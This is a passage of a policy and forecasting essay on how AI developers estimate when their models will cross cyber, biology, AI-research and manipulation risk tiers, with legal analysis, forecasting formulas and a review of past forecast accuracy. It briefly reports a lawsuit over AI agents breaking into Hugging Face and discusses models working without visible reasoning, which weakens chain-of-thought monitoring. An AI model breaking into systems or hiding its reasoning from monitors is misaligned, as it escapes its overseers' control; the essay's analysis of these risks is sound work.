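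Companies can avoid publishing their estimates. They may redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A forecast that reveals when the next large training run will finish could plausibly count as a trade secret. Companies can also keep their estimates in a separate document for the AI Office, since no state law requires a single framework. They could leave estimates of harmful manipulation out of the California version without redacting anything, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it.

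New York's and Illinois's laws contain the same duty to follow the framework and the same ban on false statements, so the same analysis applies to them. From 2028, Illinois's law also provides for an auditor with access to unredacted material. The auditor could check that a company had carried out any forecasting procedure it promised, but would have no duty to judge whether the date it forecast was sensible.

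A separate Illinois bill would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy part of the bill by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The Illinois law that passed accepts only federal rules as a substitute. Signing the EU Code therefore does not excuse a developer from any of the three state laws, and leaving a timing estimate out of its EU framework does not in itself violate them.

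A published estimate could matter in court even without SB 53. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its caption. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. In a case like this, a written estimate that a higher cyber tier was months away would be useful evidence for the state. Developers know this, so they have a reason to keep any public estimate vague.

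### Federal and company proposals

Federal policy lets officials examine models that companies have built but not yet released, but it doesn't provide forecasts of what later models will do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release.

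A future federal law might also leave out the timing estimate. CSIS compared nine state, international and company texts, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed, and found four recurring measures, none of which is a timing estimate: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and mitigation. CSIS also reports that the core elements of the state laws are already inspiring a possible federal bill.

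Anthropic's own proposal also leaves out such estimates. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. Each report would discuss "material changes in capabilities since the prior report", which means looking back over half a year. Developers would also certify every year that they follow their safety frameworks, and would be banned from making intentionally false or materially misleading statements. For cyber risks, Anthropic wants a government body to issue guidance to critical industries "as thresholds are crossed".

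The same document contains a good argument for earlier notice. Anthropic writes that stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis", and proposes starting now, whatever the pace of AI. That is sensible, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide which defences to build first, and knowing which threshold developers expect to cross next would help it choose.

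## How a timing estimate is produced

Most careful timing estimates involve the same five steps. A developer defines the tier in measurable terms, chooses an indicator with past data, projects the indicator forward, and converts the projection into a probability of reaching the tier by a given date. It then adjusts for when its own models will finish training and how much they may improve afterwards.

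METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, includes a form for reporting the estimate. For each risk, the company enters the number of months within which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that its models will exceed their current highest tier. It also gives its justification, assumptions and uncertainties. METR leaves the numbers blank and refers developers to research papers on forecasting.

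### Turning the tier into a measurement

This step should turn the wording of a tier into a test result that counts as crossing it. For cyber offence, METR's template describes a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than human experts would cost. To meet the measurable version, the model must succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The tier for AI research uses eight-hour machine learning projects or, alternatively, whether the model more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

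The template has no such number for biology. Instead, a model is presumed to meet the tier if it does about as well on proxy tests as Claude Opus 4 and two other models whose developers had already taken precautions. The template leaves the manipulation tier blank.

A measurable threshold usually leaves out part of what the tier describes. A model might solve puzzles that take people eight hours and still fail at an attack that requires hiding in a company's network for weeks. The thresholds also become outdated quickly. METR last updated the template in August 2025, and the best models now complete software tasks that take people about a week. A leading developer that copied the eight-hour figure would probably need a higher tier by now.

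People can disagree about whether a developer has met even a numerical threshold. Anthropic measures the doubling in its AI research threshold against the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its stock market filing that week, Anthropic still said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

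### Choosing an indicator

The developer now needs a series of past scores that it can extend into the future. Ideally the series covers several years, measures capabilities close to those that define the tier, and comes from a test on which the best models still score well below the maximum. Few series meet all three conditions, because models soon score near the maximum on any test that is easy to run.

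A general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, avoids part of this problem by combining many tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. But Fable leads on software engineering alone, 167 to 164. A developer that used the overall index to forecast a cyber tier could therefore misjudge which of two models was closer to it. A high index score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

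Companies also have private indicators, such as how much their own research has sped up, which can be more informative than public tests but are hard for outsiders to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so even full access would not have settled the question.

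### Extending METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely cited indicator for this purpose. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it using 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. They timed experienced professionals on most of the tasks and ran each model about eight times on each one. Then they fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

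p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The model's horizon is h, the task length at which the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%.

They then plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a plot means doubling at regular intervals. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A fit to models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days.

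Progress has since sped up. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier pace.

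To turn this into a date, a developer needs the current horizon h, the horizon H that corresponds to its tier, and the doubling time D. The number of doublings still to come is log₂(H/h), so:

wait = D × log₂(H/h)

Errors in h have a fairly small effect on the estimated date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. When METR changed its task suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, equivalent to just over two months. A correction that METR describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks.

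An error in D, by contrast, grows with the distance to the tier. Five doublings take 18 months at the current pace and 35 months at the old one. D's past value is fairly secure, since ErnestScribbler's alternative analyses changed it by less than 10%, but its future value is harder to estimate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, even a D of 3.6 months could be too long. However, the post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace depends on rapid growth in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that progress will slow once this takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

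Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as difficult for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises at a nearly steady rate with each multiple of human time. This is reassuring for today's longer horizons, but nobody can check whether it holds beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

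Those long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite contains longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of its human completion times are estimates. The working-week figure is the best available starting point for a forecast, though I would not treat it as precise to within a day or two.

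The estimated date also depends on the success rate chosen. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, a difference of 2 to 2.6 doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the gap at two doublings, so a task that a model could do half the time would take another 14 months to reach 80% at the pace of progress then, or about seven to nine months at today's pace. A criminal who can attempt an intrusion a hundred times may accept a low success rate, while a model that sabotages its developer's safety research without detection probably needs a high one, so estimates for these two tiers need different horizons.

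The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be even larger. Faisal reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that the horizon on real work at 80% success was nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. That gap equals more than five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress. A developer whose tier describes operations in messy real networks therefore cannot take the date directly from METR's trend.

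### Forecasting a benchmark score in two steps

A developer may instead want to forecast scores on a particular benchmark, for example because one of its risk tiers refers to a hacking test. Scores on a single test usually start near zero, climb quickly and flatten out near the top, rather than rising in a straight line. Often only a few models have taken the test.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, handled this by forecasting general ability first. They measured it by Elo rating, a score like a chess player's, which models earn on the website Chatbot Arena when users compare two answers and choose the better one. The first step is a straight line from release date to rating among the leading models:

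rating = c × date + d

The second is an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, fitted on all the models with data:

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The constants c, d, e and f come from the fit. For a future date, the first line gives a rating and the second converts it into a score. Using ratings as an intermediate step helps because far more models have a rating than have taken any given hacking test.

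The researchers tested the methods on 38 older models and six benchmarks, fitting each method on the earlier models and predicting the scores of the later ones. Predicting scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting Elo from the date, then scores from Elo, reduced the error to 9.5. Using a composite of other benchmark results instead of Elo did slightly better, at 8.2, but the researchers chose Elo because almost every leading model had a public rating. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how the method performs over two years.

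Their forecasts for agents (models that use tools and work through a task in many steps) had much wider ranges. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, they expected the best agents to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. On RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, they expected agents to match human experts in the same month, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extend much further after the expected date than before it. A developer filling in METR's form should likewise expect the 90% date to be further from the middle than the 10% date.

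The method assumes that general ability will predict scores for future models as it did for past ones. Pimpale and colleagues fitted it mostly to models from before developers began training them to reason at length, and warned that their forecasts of progress might therefore be too slow. Elo ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool. The method estimates only when a model will reach a given score, which may not be when it poses the danger that the tier describes.

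### From a test score to a level of risk

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to make this connection for one kind of cyberattack. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists or forecasters. In their scenario, a cybercrime group tricks employees of a large American company with targeted emails, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues divided the attack into six parts and studied the chance of success for only one of them, creating and deploying the malware.

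Forecasters in an earlier study had put that chance at 25% without AI. The researchers picked five Cybench challenges of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each challenge, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed with help from a model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder. The experts were to assume that the criminals had full access to the model's abilities, for instance by bypassing its safeguards.

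The two-hour workshop followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts gave a private estimate with a short reason, saw the others' estimates and discussed them in small groups, then gave a revised estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. It clearly helped in at least one case. For the easiest challenge, one expert began at 75% while everyone else was between 25% and 35%, and came down to 30% after the discussion.

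The experts thought that the models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve all of Cybench, their estimates ranged from 40% to 65%. A developer could use such a curve to set a measurable tier. If the tier starts at a 40% chance of success, the developer finds the difficulty level at which the curve reaches 40% and forecasts when its model will solve challenges that hard.

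At 50%, this no longer works, because a model that solves everything would be past the tier under the high estimates but not under the low ones. The two discussion groups reached opposite conclusions. One reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The other thought that isolated puzzles reveal little about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Murray and colleagues point out that better test scores would not resolve this disagreement, and they recommend studies that directly measure how much a model helps people with the real task.

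In this small pilot, only seven experts answered for every challenge, and the researchers discarded responses from two who had misread the question. Experts had 15 minutes per challenge and saw them in order of difficulty, which some felt had pushed their estimates upwards. They also disagreed about what "can solve" meant, since a model might succeed once in many attempts or every time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to risk models with dozens of uncertain quantities. Experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity at five levels of AI capability, and the two rounds take place over a longer period.

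### Asking experts for the date

A developer can also ask people directly when its models will reach the tier, without using an indicator. A good question specifies the company, the event, the deadline and the resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. For example, a developer could ask, "What is the probability that by 31 December 2028 our risk committee will have recorded that any of our models, released or not, has reached cyber tier 3 as defined in version 2.1 of our framework?" A vaguer question, such as when AI will become dangerous to computer networks, would lead each expert to forecast something different.

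The developer can fix the date and ask for a probability, as in this example, or fix the probability and ask for a date ("By when is it as likely as not?"). It should ask both, so that it can catch inconsistent answers before combining them. For example, an expert who gives a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and then names mid-2028 as the even-odds date has made a mistake. Staff know the training plans and unpublished test results, but they have a stake in the answer, so the panel should include outsiders too.

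Suppose three experts put the chance that a model will reach a higher risk tier by a certain date at 1%, 30% and 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 30%, while the ordinary average is 24%. The median would still be 30% if the first expert had answered 20%, so one extreme view can't move it far.

The mean of log odds gives more weight to confident answers. Each probability p becomes odds, p/(1 − p), so that 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The developer takes the logarithm of each expert's odds, averages the logarithms and converts the result back:

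L = average of ln(p/(1 − p))

pooled probability = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

For these three experts, the result is about 12%, less than half the median. That is reasonable if the first expert knows something the others don't, such as that the company has cancelled its next training run, but not if that expert is overconfident. An answer of exactly 0% makes the calculation impossible, because its log odds are infinitely negative.

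The developer should choose a method for combining the estimates before seeing them, because the choice can more than halve the result. It can build a full distribution by pooling the answers for each quarter separately. The same arithmetic could combine different companies' estimates into an industry forecast.

Forecasters often combine trends with judgement. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* starts with the long-run trend, which implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. It raises the middle estimate to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and sets the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. A developer that adjusts a trend in this way should record the original figure and the reason for the change, so that readers can separate the data from the judgement.

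### Adjusting for training runs and later gains

Turning a trend line into a date also requires the developer's training schedule, which outsiders seldom know, because new models arrive only at intervals. If the trend crosses a tier's threshold in March but the next model finishes training in July, the developer will first have a model past the threshold in July.

An estimate based on METR's trend also needs a correction for release dates. Kwa and colleagues dated each model by its public announcement, but under the Code, developers estimate when they will have the model. If a company typically tests models internally for three months before announcing them, an unadjusted estimate will be about three months late.

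Models also improve after training, as people build better scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work). Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, and 62% with the best public one. They expected leading agents to reach 90% on that test in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple one, a gap of almost two years. For Cybench, the gap was only six months, perhaps because fewer people had tried to optimise for it.

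An existing model can therefore reach a higher tier without any new training. A trend built from models with good scaffolds already includes some of the past improvement in scaffolds, so the adjustment should cover only gains beyond that trend. Otherwise, developers would count the same gain twice.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer's best model in December 2026 has a horizon of 40 hours on hacking tasks, and the next cyber tier corresponds to 320 hours, about two months of full-time work for a skilled person. The horizon must grow eightfold, or double three times, to reach that tier. This would take 12 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which is close to the latest pace, or 21 months if it doubles every seven.

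The developer isn't sure that 320 hours is the right threshold. The right threshold could be half or twice that, which would remove or add one doubling, so the possible waits now run from 8 to 28 months.

The company also finishes one large training run every six months, in May and November, starting in May 2027. It will have a model beyond the tier only when the first run after the trend crosses the threshold is complete:

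| Threshold | Doublings left | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 2 | 8 months; run of November 2027 | 14 months; run of May 2028 |
| 320 hours | 3 | 12 months; run of May 2028 | 21 months; run of November 2028 |
| 640 hours | 4 | 16 months; run of May 2028 | 28 months; run of May 2029 |

The training schedule changes the range of 8 to 28 months to one of 11 to 29 months, and puts three of the six outcomes on the May 2028 run. If the company delays that run by four months, its estimate becomes about four months later, even though the technology hasn't changed.

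In the table's fast case with a 320-hour threshold, the November 2027 model reaches 269 hours and the May 2028 model reaches 761. The first model to cross the threshold therefore reaches more than double it, so safeguards designed for a model that only just crosses may be too weak.

To get probabilities, the developer has to weight the outcomes. Suppose it considers the two doubling times equally likely and gives the three thresholds weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. The chance of crossing is then 12.5% by November 2027, 62.5% by May 2028, 87.5% by November 2028 and 100% by May 2029. Nobody should be certain of this, so the developer sets aside a 10% chance that progress stalls or the test proves misleading, and reduces each figure by a tenth. A statement in the form that the Code allows could then read:

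> We estimate an 11% chance of having a model beyond our current highest tier for cyber offence by November 2027, 56% by May 2028, 79% by November 2028 and 90% by May 2029. We assume that the time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every four to seven months and that we complete a large training run every six months. The main uncertainties are whether 320-hour test tasks correspond to real attacks and whether better scaffolds will bring the date forward.

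The last of these uncertainties has a large effect. If better scaffolds doubled every model's horizon, five of the six outcomes would move to an earlier run, and the chance of a crossing by November 2027 would rise from 11% to 45%. The Code also allows an estimate that gives only the range "November 2027 to May 2029", which would not show readers this effect.

### Why the method suits some risks better than others

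Cyber offence and parts of AI research suit this approach because the tests resemble the dangerous activity. A model either breaks into the test system or fails, a computer can check the result, and researchers can time human experts on the same task. The current score and the threshold are in the same unit, so developers can apply the formula.

Extrapolation works less well for AI research that depends on judgement. As part of its November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the required standard, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to calculate a doubling time. A developer can therefore estimate with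 some confidence when its models will reach a tier based on routine research engineering, but can hardly do so for a tier based on choosing research directions.

For biological weapons, risk tiers usually depend on how much a model helps a person, who still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Developers measure that help by comparing people with and without the model, which takes months and produces one data point, while a software test can produce hundreds. Written tests are quicker and cheaper, but Anthropic's models passed most of them, and the results didn't settle whether the danger was real. A developer that forecasts a model will score 95% on a virology exam by next summer can predict when the exam will stop being useful, but not how far the model is from helping a novice succeed, because nobody knows which exam score corresponds to that.

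Manipulation doesn't even have an agreed unit of measurement. Its effect depends on the audience, how often they talk to the model, what other information they see and whether they know someone is trying to influence them. A developer could measure how far one conversation shifts opinions and extrapolate that, but inferring anything from it about the kinds of manipulation the Code covers is largely guesswork.

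For these two risks, a developer has to rely mainly on direct elicitation, and an honest estimate will usually cover a wide range of dates. If the developer's biology estimate is as narrow as its cyber estimate, the AI Office has good reason to ask what justifies that precision.

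## How accurate forecasts of capability thresholds have been

Forecasters have mostly expected AI models to reach difficult or dangerous capabilities later than they did. Some recent forecasts of time horizons were late by a few months, while most participants in a study of biological risk were wrong about a virology test by at least five years. In the main exception, also from biology, experts greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory.

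Few of these forecasts were about a company's own risk tiers. Most were about test scores, which are easier to check, so the forecasts are only indirect evidence about the timing estimates that the Code requires.

### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

In March 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities. For the paper, professional forecasters estimated when future models would do well on tests of persuasion, hacking, self-reasoning and self-proliferation (acquiring resources and copying itself without help). The median dates for the different capabilities ran from about 2025 to 2029. Hacking seems to belong at the early end of that range. By September 2026, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires far more than the paper's hacking puzzles did.

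A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The organisers could later check 38 of its 172 questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and domain experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on three written benchmarks. Across all four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

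Individual participants also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still no better than the trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, for which a trend is hard to beat. Still, a developer should ask for a good reason when its staff want to move a date away from the trend line.

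The largest error about a dangerous capability was in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants expected it would take until after 2030 for a model to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top team.

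*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Among the forecasting participants, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match the top team. A government that had planned around the forecast dates would have expected five more years to prepare for a capability that already existed.

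The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them what METR's longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

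The panel also estimated when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's chart with OpenAI's internal data implies that OpenAI had reached about 11 hours on METR's tasks in 2026. If so, the experts' median was about four years too late.

### Benchmark and time-horizon forecasts for 2025 and 2026

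At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how the best models would score on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. Pimpale and colleagues published trend-based forecasts for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks, so the judgement of a crowd and a statistical method can be set side by side:

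| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Survey median | Trend forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | None | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | None | 40.7% |

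The survey's forecasts were accurate on the whole. Its participants were unusual in that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most thought this could end very badly. Those who expected machines to reach that level soonest were no more accurate about the benchmarks than the rest.

Both methods underestimated progress on Cybench, the benchmark closest to one of the Code's four specified risks. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 66% in January 2026 and 90% that December. Interpolating along their curve gives 82% in about July 2026, roughly six months after agents actually reached that score. An error of that size would leave no lead time for a developer that needs six months to build safeguards.

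Epoch AI read the reasons that some participants gave for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely mistakes. Some judged the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The second mistake could also affect forecasts of risk tiers, since an outsider has to predict both what a company's model can do and what the company will disclose.

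The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon at 50% success have also predicted dates that were too late, but by a smaller margin. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the newest models had a time horizon of about a working week, which is close to her 80th percentile. The difference between 24 and 40 hours is about three quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the current pace.

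Cotra's correction may be further off than her original forecast. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. November's figure is less than half of that. Both measurements are too rough to show which forecast is closer, but a single surprising model is weak grounds for changing a forecast this much.

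A more recent forecast concerns the length of task that models can complete without writing down their reasoning. This matters for loss of control because companies monitor models partly by reading that reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is imprecise because the model did so well on the tests. Even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

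Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives two reasons why he underestimated AI progress. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace didn't last. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so models that still do badly on a test may be much closer to solving it than they appear. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

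### Developers' warnings and declared crossings

Developers have sometimes warned publicly that their models were close to reaching a higher risk tier. These warnings are the closest public equivalent to timing estimates with known outcomes, though none of those in the table below included a probability or a specific date.

OpenAI first warned in February 2025 that it expected its models to reach its High level for biology soon. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for its deep research tool, it wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It repeated the warning in June and treated ChatGPT agent as High in July. OpenAI gave a similar warning for cybersecurity in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High the following February.

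When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that its next model had a substantial probability of needing ASL-3 safeguards. It activated them in May for Claude Opus 4.

Google DeepMind uses a more systematic method, setting an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level so that a model should set off the alert before it reaches the level. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for the first cyber level by June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the one for the first CBRN level in August. When the company released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it reported that the model had reached neither level.

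| Developer and tier | Public warning | Tier declared or treated as reached | Notice | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology) | February 2025 | July 2025 | Just under 5 months | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (CBRN weapons) | February 2025 | May 2025 | 3 months | Could not rule the tier out |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | November 2025 | February 2026 | 2.5 months | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
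| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | August 2026 | September 2026 | Less than 1 month | Could not rule it out at first, then confirmed it |
| Google DeepMind, first cyber level | June 2025 | Not reached by November 2025 | At least 5 months | Alert only |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | August 2025 | Not reached by November 2025 | At least 3 months | Alert only |

In the four cases where a company acted, outsiders had between a few weeks and five months of notice. That is too little time for anyone to build safeguards from scratch or for a government to prepare hospitals or power companies. The companies knew more than outsiders did, and Anthropic, for example, had started building its ASL-3 protections several months before it warned the public.

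The warnings that preceded crossings were correct, but this is weak evidence of forecasting accuracy, because a company that says its models will cross a threshold "soon" will eventually be right unless progress stops. The Google DeepMind alerts show that models can also remain close to a threshold for some time. The company considered it possible that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the next few months would reach the cyber level, but five months later it had declared no crossing.

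The decisions in the last column also make the dates hard to compare with a forecast of capability. Anthropic and OpenAI initially acted because they could not show that their models were below the tier. A more confident company, or one with better tests, might have declared the same model safe and reported the crossing a year later. The date of a declared crossing therefore depends on the developer's caution as well as its technology. The developer also makes both the forecast and the decision that determines whether the forecast was accurate.

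### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a forecast that includes a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose a developer gives an 80% chance that its model will reach the next cyber tier within 12 months. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the model does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a useful minimum standard. Because the error is squared, confident mistakes score much worse. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad scores 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

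The AI Digest survey allows the same calculation for actual risk tiers. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models in each of the four categories of its 2023 Preparedness Framework during 2025:

| Category | Change in level | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
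| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Category removed | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The same people had predicted most of the benchmarks well, but that did not enable them to predict when OpenAI would raise its risk levels. Three questions are far too few to measure anyone's skill, though, and all three errors are underestimates only because all three events happened.

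Persuasion has no score. OpenAI removed the category when it redrew its tiers in April 2025, while the forecast was still open, so nobody can now tell whether the 40% estimate was too high or too low.

A range such as "one to five years" cannot be scored in this way because it gives no probability. Suppose the model reaches the tier after 18 months. A reader who assumes the company considered every year in the range equally likely would put the chance of a crossing within two years at 25%, for a score of 0.56. A reader who assumes the company expected an early date might put it at 70%, for a score of 0.09. If the model takes six years, the range was wrong, but nobody can tell whether the company had thought such a delay almost impossible or fairly likely.

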